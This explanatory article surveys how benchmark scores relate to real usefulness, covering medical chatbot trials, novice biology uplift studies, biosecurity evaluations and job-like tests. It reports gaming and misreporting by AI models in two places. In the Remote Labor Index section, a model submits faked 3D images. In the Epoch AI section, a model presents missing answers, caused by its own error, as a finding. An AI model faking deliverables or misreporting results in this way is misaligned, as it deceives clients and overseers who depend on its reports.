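Patients can give a chatbot false information as well as too little. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured how models handle false information by altering 10,932 questions from five sets, including MedQA and Humanity's Last Exam. For each question, a language model wrote false statements that supported the wrong options but were meant to leave the correct answer unchanged. One statement cited a made-up, official-sounding threshold that pointed to the wrong treatment for a melanoma.

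The researchers tested 11 model configurations, first on the original questions and then with one false statement added. Average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. The models changed 51.5% of their originally correct answers, usually to the option that the false statement supported. Statements presented as guidelines or other official documents had the largest effect, changing 69.5% of correct answers.

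| Model | Original accuracy | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 83.5% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 81.3% | 36.1% |

The two models' scores differed by about 2 points on the original questions, but Gemini abandoned its correct answers almost twice as often as the other model.

Some of the changed answers may have been reasonable. Clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed a sample of the altered questions, and in 84.3% of 89 reviews they judged the original answer still correct. If the same holds for the whole set, about 16% of the items are doubtful. Even if models had changed their answers on all of those, they would still have changed about 42% of their correct answers on the rest. Exam candidates also normally assume that the facts in a question are true, so a model that accepts an apparent hospital guideline is partly following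 exam conventions.

Models did much better when they saw competing claims. In another version, every wrong option had a false statement supporting it and the right option had a true one. Average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as on the original questions, and the stronger commercial models changed fewer than 10% of their correct answers. A single false claim with nothing to contradict it is therefore more dangerous than competing claims, and a worried person who has read something online may include such a claim in their question.

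### How far the results apply to newer models

Rebecca Payne, the trial's lead doctor, says in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". The trial supports this for three models from 2024, none of which reasoned at length before answering. Current models might ask better questions or give clearer advice. Bean and colleagues say that newer models will probably score higher on medical exams, but that it is unclear whether users would benefit.

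The participants were also acting out illnesses they had only read about, so they felt no pain or fear and could not check the symptoms on their own bodies. A real patient might describe an illness better because they can check their symptoms, or worse because of stress. Since the result depends on both the person and the model, a poor result does not show which was responsible. A clearer interface or a short lesson in describing symptoms could change the result without any change in the model.

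A larger trial could show whether the finding holds elsewhere. Huazhong University of Science and Technology registered it as *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. In the trial, 6,360 people used either the Chinese model DeepSeek or an ordinary search engine. It finished in July 2025, but no results have appeared.

Some newer models still have difficulty choosing the right level of care, even when they are given the case directly rather than through a user. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested whether 16 ChatGPT models could choose correctly between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care in 45 cases. The best model, o1-mini, was right 78% of the time, so a person who always followed its advice would make the wrong choice in more than a fifth of such cases. Newer models were no better overall.

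OpenAI launched a health product, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested it on 60 written cases, each under 16 sets of conditions. ChatGPT Health recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. For example, it told people with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see someone within 24 to 48 hours. When friends or relatives in a case played down the symptoms, its advice on borderline cases often became less urgent. The 52% figure depends on which emergencies the doctors who wrote the cases chose and probably also on the format of the prompt, as scores on multiple-choice exams do.

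### Trials in which people benefited

Patients have had better experiences with chatbots that interview them and pass the results to a doctor. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested one called PreA with 2,069 patients and relatives at two hospitals in western China. PreA asked about the patient's problem for about three and a half minutes, then wrote a report for the specialist. It ran on a small model of the GPT-4 generation, so its success did not come from using a more advanced model than those in the Oxford trial.

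Consultations lasted an average of 3.14 minutes for patients who had used the PreA chatbot on their own, compared with 4.41 minutes for those who had not, although PreA users spent more time in total when the chat is included. They rated the ease of communication at 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44 among patients who had not used it. Help from staff made no significant difference, which suggests that people could manage the chatbot by themselves.

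Doctors also rated the reports' value for coordinating care at 3.69 out of 5, compared with 1.73 in the control group. This comparison favors PreA because the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex. Patients knew whether they had used the chatbot, which may also have affected their ratings. The main outcomes were time and experience, so the trial does not show whether PreA made anyone healthier. But it shows that a chatbot can be useful when it asks the questions and a specialist interprets the answers. The Oxford participants lost most of the benefit of the models' knowledge at those two steps.

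Google tried a similar arrangement with its medical chatbot AMIE at a clinic in Boston. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, 98 patients talked to it up to five days before an appointment, while doctors watched the conversations live. In more than half of cases, its suggestions included the diagnosis that was eventually confirmed. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the doctors never had to stop a conversation on the safety grounds set in advance, but corrected or added to as many as six. The study, which Google's parent company paid for, is reasonable evidence that supervised use is feasible. It had no comparison group, so it cannot show that patients did better than they would have without AMIE.

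Software made specifically for checking symptoms may help people without a doctor's involvement. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of how patients' plans and actual care changed after they used such a tool. The patients were less uncertain afterwards and used health services more appropriately.

Medical training can make a general chatbot much more useful to the person using it. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. On a case of a rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and 0%. Medical students know which findings matter and can judge whether a suggestion fits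 them, so they are better placed than the public to use a model's answers.

Better diagnoses on paper do not necessarily improve patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial at 16 facilities in Kenya, where clinicians treated 9,691 patients with or without a language model's help. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the model group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial found no sign that the model harmed patients, but treatment failed so rarely in both groups that the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

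## Biology tests and novices in a laboratory

Developers and governments use written biology tests to look for early signs of danger in AI models. Much biological knowledge is dual-use, meaning it serves medicine but could also help someone cause harm. Developers and governments worry that a model could give an unskilled person help that used to require a trained specialist. A laboratory trial can test this directly, but it takes months. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, reports that companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. They therefore begin with written tests.

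### What the tests ask

LAB-Bench is a multiple-choice test of practical research skills. Models have to recall published findings, read figures and tables, interpret DNA sequences and work out why an experiment failed. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 279 questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting, 172 of which need an image. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that virologists developed the questions and that the test excludes explicitly hazardous material.

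Experts scored only 21.1% on the text-only part of VCT, partly because the marking is strict. Each question lists several statements, and a candidate earns the point only by identifying all the true ones and no others. Someone with a 78% chance of judging each of six statements correctly, independently of the others, would get the whole question right about 23% of the time (0.78⁶). The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except colleagues and language models.

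Models overtook the experts in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialities. LAB-Bench's successor, *LABBench2* (2026), requires written answers and often requires the model to find or open documents first. Models were 26% to 46% less accurate on it than on the original.

### The laboratory trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that outperform experts on written tests also help novices in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. All participants received four hours of training in using language models, and then 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 76 to use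 the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

The trial ran from June to August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five tasks. They had a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to find out which methods and materials to use. All the biological materials were low-risk, and the scientists who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

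The trial's three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together they stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Before the trial began, the researchers registered its main outcome as the share of participants who completed all three.

Four of the 77 people with models did so, compared with five of the 76 without.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
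|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

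### Why nine successes cannot show zero effect

The interval for the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, points out in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can change the result. The group with models would have needed about 13 successes for a significant difference from the internet group, which had five.

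Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. Far fewer did, so the trial had little power, which is the probability of detecting a real effect. If models had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If they had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%.

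The trial did rule out a large absolute effect. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12% without models and 27% with them, a gain of 15 percentage points. The 95% interval for the actual difference runs from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9. But the forecast also implied that models would multiply the success rate by 2.25, and the trial cannot rule out that ratio. Whether the absolute gain or the ratio matters more depends on the danger. A few extra points would make little difference to a college course, but doubling a small success rate could matter a great deal if many people attempted something catastrophic.

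### Signs of a modest benefit

Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so its result is weaker evidence than the registered outcome.

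The clearest benefit was in cell culture, where the group with models succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without (P = 0.025). The researchers tested four tasks separately and did not adjust for this. A simple correction would require a P value below 0.0125, so this result would no longer be significant.

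People with models also got further through the tasks they did not finish. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a group that leads at an early step in a task will tend to lead at the next. Still, the pattern across tasks makes a small benefit more likely than none.

### Novices at a computer

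A study published in the same month found a much larger benefit on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices questions or programming problems from eight sets, including VCT, LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Some novices had access to several leading models, and others had only the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

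Novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" than novices without them, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This is an odds ratio; accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. On VCT, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without models and 41.3% with them, while experts scored 31.0%. On a test of molecular biology, experts scored higher than novices with models, 32.5% to 25.3%.

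Only ten people answered the written questions, typically two per question, and they switched between the two conditions from one task to the next. A few participants also found some of the questions online. The researchers asked them not to look at the answers and cut short data collection for Humanity's Last Exam. Novices with models beat the best model working alone most clearly on that test (27.8% to 21.1%), so leaked answers might explain some of their lead.

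On most of the other tests, the models did better alone than novices did with their help. On LAB-Bench, the models scored 60.5% alone, while novices using them scored 42.2%. The medical trial also found that models did better alone, but in this study novices with a model still did far better than people without one.

### What could explain the difference

Both studies used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models cannot explain why the studies disagree. The laboratory participants had up to 156 hours, which was no less than the participants in the other study had.

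A more likely explanation is that a novice can pass a written test by copying the model's answers, provided they are correct. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. In a laboratory, a novice with the right answer still has to carry out the work by hand and notice when something goes wrong.

One of the computer tasks, a long virology problem, gives some support to this explanation. Everyone received the key scientific paper, and access to a model no longer gave novices a measurable advantage. Novices with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

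The model also gets less feedback in the laboratory than on a computer, where it can have access to the whole problem. In the laboratory it has only what the user describes or photographs, and 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows how to handle equipment better than text does.

A lack of tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill people gain through practice, was not the only obstacle. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a colleague (2026) re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks, looking at a planning step in the cloning task that participants could complete entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 participants with access to models as having chosen suitable materials. Only 12 of them succeeded in the laboratory, which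 suggests a success rate of 21% for the manual work.

According to the notebooks, many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Some of what looked like poor manual skill was therefore bad planning, and the models had often given incorrect advice. The 41% may still be too high an estimate for novices in general, because people who planned well may also have been better at the manual work.

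Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better. Newer models might therefore help novices more, but the reanalysis cannot show by how much because it involved no new laboratory work. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn biosecurity professionals against relying on novices' inexperience for protection. The trial gives this warning some support, since more than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive without a teacher or a model.

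### Ruling a danger out and showing that it is real

Knowledge is necessary for dangerous laboratory work but not sufficient. A low score on a good test is reassuring, because a model cannot pass on knowledge it lacks. A high score does not show whether a user could succeed with the model's help, because the user must still ask the right questions, recognise bad advice, obtain materials and do the work.

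An invented example shows how unequal the two results are as evidence. Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that a new model would give novices substantial help. A model that would do so has a 95% chance of scoring above experts, and one that would not has a 50% chance. Bayes' rule then gives:

- after a low score, 0.20 × 0.05/(0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.50) ≈ 2%;
- after a high score, 0.20 × 0.95/(0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.50) ≈ 32%.

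A low score nearly rules out that a model is harmful, while a high score only moderately raises the estimated probability that it is. Once a test is saturated, a high score is weak evidence. If harmless models also have a 95% chance of beating the experts, a high score leaves the estimate unchanged at 20%.

Luca Righetti, who helped run the laboratory trial, writes for METR that companies could previously help rule out risks by showing that their models scored below experts on biology tests. They largely lost that argument in 2025, when models passed the experts on most of the tests.

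A low score is reassuring only if the model scored low because it lacked the knowledge. On the long virology problem, two models refused most or all of the questions, and Zhang and colleagues scored each refusal as zero. A user who got past the refusals might have found that the models knew a great deal. Nearly 90% of the participants with models did not indicate any difficulty with safeguards.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue from examples of models' guidance that the models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. More cautious readers question whether accurate guidance is enough to establish the danger. Only a trial with people can show how well users can act on that guidance.

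The laboratory trial does not settle the question either, because it covered novices working alone with models from 2025, on separate and partly simplified tasks, in a laboratory that was already set up. Trained scientists might gain more from a model because they can recognise its mistakes. Righetti proposes running such trials perhaps twice a year and using them to check the written tests that companies can still run on every model. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, but it took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

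### What developers do once the tests are saturated

Developers now combine harder tests with an overall judgement and keep safeguards in place when they are unsure. They explain these decisions in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, uses two thresholds. Anthropic judged that the model met the lower one because it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It judged "with some uncertainty" that the model did not meet the higher one, which would require replacing the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

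Anthropic therefore released Fable to the public with biology safeguards and limited Mythos, which has looser safeguards, to vetted users. It kept this arrangement for version 5.2 in November, when biomedical organisations could apply for access to Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

OpenAI has added tests that are closer to research, three of which Turner (2026) describes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. In one, the model predicts whether experiments will support a hypothesis, and is graded against 21 results that academics have not yet published. The answers should not be in the training data, but 21 results are too few for small differences between models to mean much. In the other two, the model develops new methods for computational biology and carries out a simulated laboratory workflow.

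Another OpenAI test, BioBasicsBench, consists of 100 routine laboratory tasks with raw experimental data. OpenAI argues in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* that older benchmarks rely on charts and images selected for scientific papers, and so may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. These tests all measure what a model can do by itself, not what a novice could do with its help.

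Safeguards can also block legitimate scientists and students. In August, Anthropic made Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests to reduce false alarms, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Anthropic continued to bar dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

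## From stating a concept to completing paid work

In the medical and laboratory trials, people often failed to get results using a model's knowledge. A model that works alone has no user to misunderstand it, but it may still fail to apply its knowledge. Researchers have looked for this failure in small exercises, such as writing a rhyme after explaining the rhyme scheme, and in projects that clients pay professionals to do.

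### Defining a concept and using it

A teacher who asks for the definition of a haiku checks only a tiny part of what a student could do with haikus. This works because people misunderstand things in a few regular ways. A student who thinks the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will give a wrong definition and also write wrong poems. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) build on this idea in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a rule f that accepts or rejects every possible example, and write f* for the correct rule. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if, for every interpretation f that a person might hold,

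f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*.

Answering the keystone questions correctly therefore shows that a person understands the concept, but not that a model does, because a model might interpret the concept in a way no person would. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "potemkin understanding" for cases where a model answers the keystone questions correctly but gets the concept wrong elsewhere.

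They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using the definition of each concept as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to judge whether examples fitted the concept, write new examples that met set conditions, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit. The table shows how often the models succeeded on these tasks with concepts they had defined correctly.

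| Task | All seven models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify (chance is 50%) | 72.5% | 75.5% | 71.5% | 76.5% |
| Generate | 60% | 77% | 62% | 61% |
| Edit | 60% | 71% | 64% | 48% |

(The paper gives failure rates and doubles them for classification, so that guessing counts as a rate of 1. Its overall figure of 0.55 for that task means that 27.5% of answers were wrong.)

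In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. It then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and when asked, it recognised that the word did not rhyme.

The study's main weakness is that it did not measure how people perform on the same tasks. Its argument holds only if people who can define a concept can also use it, but a student can recite the definition of a Shakespearean sonnet and still write a bad one. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of errors that someone who understood the concept would not make. Each example is convincing, but the examples do not show how often people would fail the same tasks. If people who gave correct definitions classified 85% of the items correctly, their error rate would be about half that of the models.

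A single definition is also weak evidence that a model understands a concept. The researchers therefore ran a simulation in which a model had to classify several examples correctly as well to pass. This improved later results only modestly. However, they counted a model as successful only if it answered ten further questions correctly, and a model with a 95% chance of getting each one right would get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

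Mancoridis and colleagues attribute many of the failures to incoherence, meaning that a model holds conflicting versions of the same concept. They had models write an example or a counterexample and later judge what they had written. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 2%. Yet R1 got more than half of the editing tasks wrong, so incoherence cannot be the main explanation for its failures. R1 also did worse at editing than DeepSeek V3, which does not reason at length before answering.

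In a second experiment, models wrote new questions related to MMLU questions they had answered correctly, answered them, and then graded the answers. The grade differed from the expected one in about 31% of cases. This figure includes errors in grading as well as errors in using a concept. In the published example, Claude described two people, one whose father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but rejected that answer when grading it.

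All these models date from early 2025 or before, so their failure rates should not be applied to current models. The study's lasting contribution is its argument that a test valid for people is valid for a model only if the model's mistakes resemble human ones. A developer has to check whether they do.

### Easy questions, answered correctly every time

Current models still make mistakes that few people would make. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) measures how often they do this, using 544 questions that most people can answer. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

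The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variations. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that the variations change the wording, objects or layout. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try. They scored 100% when one success within a family was enough, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variations. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score, at 92.4%.

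The leading models can therefore do every type of task in the test, but not every time. Weaker models are far less consistent, and for one of the 18 models the lenient score was 80 points higher than the strict score.

These figures overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results are less relevant to text-only work.

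Applied work needs the stricter score because a job consists of many steps, and nobody tells the model which of its answers are wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it completes n steps without an error with probability pⁿ. For 20 steps at 97% each,

0.97²⁰ ≈ 54%.

A clerk who checks every result can use a model that gets 3% of its answers wrong, since few answers have to be discarded. If a company let the same model process invoices unattended, almost half of the batches of 20 would contain a mistake.

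The calculation is too pessimistic if the model checks its own work. If it finds and repairs half of its mistakes, the chance of an error-free run rises to 74%. Burnham, writing for Epoch AI, expects models to catch many such slips during a larger task, and therefore doubts that trick questions matter much in practice. Only a test of larger tasks can show whether models do catch them.

### Four tests that resemble jobs

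OpenAI built GDPval to measure how well models do professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. The evaluation compares the quality of a model's finished product with that of an expert's. In 2025 the best models were already approaching the experts.

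In the paper, models did better when the task came with more context, which helps to explain such a high result. An employee usually has to gather that context, so a test that supplies it leaves out part of the job.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that tests AI models on whole freelance commissions. It was created for the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, the organisations behind Humanity's Last Exam. The details here come from 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the July update. The 240 projects came from freelancers on Upwork and range from architectural drawings to animation and web applications. Each includes a client's brief and input files. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9. Human graders compare the model's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would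 accept it.

The best system completed 2.5% of projects acceptably in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5 had attempted only 218 projects when US export controls interrupted the test, so its score represents about 35 successes. If it had failed all the remaining projects, it would still have been well ahead at 14.6%. The other two models differ by about five projects, too few to establish which is better.

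In October, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first, each meeting 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee. The work on every task would still have been rejected or sent back for revision.

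GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on GPQA Diamond. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that it also scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Yet when the model ran a small experiment for Epoch AI, it made mistakes that a reader would hardly predict from those two scores. It set the limit on response length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models under test. Nordfors had the same problem when he tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on GPQA Diamond, but he recognised it and raised the limit.

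Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style to follow but still produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer made a simple one. Both models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis.

Hong (2026) tested six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November. None of them, including the two in the title, met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

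The lowest scores come from GDPx, a test of AI agents in 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. The best model scored 12%, and almost every model scored zero in finance and law (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, *GDPx*, 2026).

| Test | Work | Standard | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Deliverables from 44 occupations | An expert's work | Approaching experts (2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | A client would accept it | 16.1% of projects (July 2026) |
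| Epoch AI's tasks | Research, writing and design | Criteria for an employee | 65% of criteria, no task accepted (October 2026) |
| GDPx | Agent tasks in 11 specialised fields | Solving the task | 12% (November 2026) |

Scores on applied tests evidently depend on the choice of test as much as exam scores do. GDPx scores are low by design, because Kan and colleagues wanted tasks that the best models solve less than a fifth of the time. They call GDPval "woefully inadequate" for today's agents, but they have an interest in saying so because they made a rival test. Some GDPx scores are also low because safety filters stopped models from working on biology, cybersecurity and alignment tasks.

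Epoch AI's average has a similar bias. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If a test drops each task once models can do it reliably, the models will always look incapable of the job, even as they take over more of it.

Practitioners have reported much better experiences with some of the same models. Writers at Latent.Space, a publication for AI engineers, used GPT-6 Astra for more than 20 billion tokens of practical work and concluded that it is a fully capable AI engineer, able to deploy and debug whole systems in one attempt. Their conclusion is an impression from enthusiastic users rather than a measured success rate, but it fits Epoch AI's finding that models are strongest at well-defined technical work.

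### What exams leave out

The flask question contains all the relevant information in one sentence, and its answer is a word or a number. A Remote Labor Index project may come as a folder of drawings that the model has to open in suitable software, and deliverables across the index span 72 file types. The model also has to decide what the client wants and keep its decisions consistent for hours, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

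Test makers have moved quickly in this direction. The index that Artificial Analysis used in October 2026 contained nine tests, none of them multiple choice. Tests in which the model uses tools made up 70% of the weight, while two sets of short-answer questions still made up 25%.

Some of the new scoring rules also penalise inconsistency. In AutomationBench-AA, which covers routine work in business software, a model that breaks a safety rule gets no credit for the task, even if it finishes. In GDP.pdf, which requires answers based on long documents, a response must meet every criterion.

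Realistic tasks are slow and expensive to grade. Model graders do well when they can compare short answers with a reference, but the Center for AI Safety found that they could not replace people on the Remote Labor Index. The model graders overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold and Opus 4.8's by a factor of about 2.5. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of its 3D model. A grader could discover this only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry, which is the kind of work that is difficult for AI agents.

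Burnham argues that reasoning tests remain useful alongside such projects. When a model fails a long project, the result alone does not show whether the model misread a drawing, forgot an instruction or reasoned badly. A narrower test can separate these causes. In Epoch AI's newsletter, he advises giving up at least one feature of the classic exam: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, or problems that human experts can already solve. He dropped the text-only format in a test that used an IKEA manual and labelled furniture parts. When asked in which step a part first appears, the best models were right only about 40% of the time.

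### The case for exam scores

A test can be unrealistic and still be informative. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so a model that does better in science exams usually does better in programming too. Epoch AI relies on this to combine many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A scale of this type can describe the score s of a model with general ability C on a benchmark with difficulty D as

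s = σ(a(C − D)),

where σ is the logistic function, as before, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates models. Each model has one value of C for all benchmarks. If abilities in different subjects were unrelated, no single value could fit a model's results, and the index would predict nothing.

Under this formula, the score s changes with ability at a rate of a·s(1 − s), which is 0.25a at 50% but only 0.04a at 96%. The same improvement in ability therefore raises a nearly saturated score by about a sixth as much as a score of 50%. An index avoids this problem by adding harder benchmarks as the old ones stop distinguishing models.

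Moritz Hardt, who helped run the experiment on equal practice described earlier, defends benchmarks as a way to rank models. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" and considers them broken but repairable. In his view, a benchmark can show a researcher which of two methods is better, even if 80% on the test does not mean 80% anywhere else.

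Earlier results support him. Neither the faulty answer keys in Humanity's Last Exam nor the clues in Balepur and Rudinger's answer options changed the ranking of models much. The Remote Labor Index is an even clearer case, because its model graders ranked the models roughly correctly but greatly overstated their success rates.

How far this defence goes depends on what someone wants to predict.

**Which model is better.** Exams do this well for models that are far apart. They do it less well for the leaders, and not only because of saturation. Suppose two benchmarks have a correlation of r across all models, and the leading models' abilities vary by only a fraction u as much as those of the whole group. With the same amount of noise, the correlation among the leaders is

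r′ = ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²).

If r is 0.95 and u is 0.1, r′ is only 0.29. Two tests whose scores correlate almost perfectly across ten years of models can therefore rank different models first among those available this month.

Overall and field-specific rankings disagree in practice. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. In GDPx, Opus 5.5 did best in quantitative trading and chip design, Gemini 4 Carbon in biology, and GPT-6 Astra in materials science. A buyer with a particular job in mind should therefore prefer a test from that field to an overall ranking.

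A model's ranking does not show how well it will do on a job. Fable 5 led the Remote Labor Index in July and still failed more than four projects in five. The result also depends on the setup around the model. All three leading models worked in a system where a separate critic agent inspected the deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The spending limit was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models, because Fable's tokens cost more. An exam score describes the model under exam conditions, so it does not reflect the tools, instructions and budget that a company would use with it.

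An analyst who compared exam scores with job results across many models might be able to predict results on jobs similar to those in the data. The predictions would depend on which jobs the analyst chose, though, because the best models' results on the four tests above range from 12% to near-expert quality.

A good average score on the right job doesn't show that a model is safe to rely on, because that also depends on how often it fails and whether anyone would notice. An unfinished drawing is an obvious failure that wastes some time, but faked images or a faulty experiment presented as a discovery may pass inspection. Two models with the same success rate can differ greatly in how safe they are to rely on, as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 did on MedMisBench. Anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised has to test it repeatedly on the kind of work it will do and read the failures.

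### Tasks that take people more than a day

Models can now do long applied tasks. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted them.

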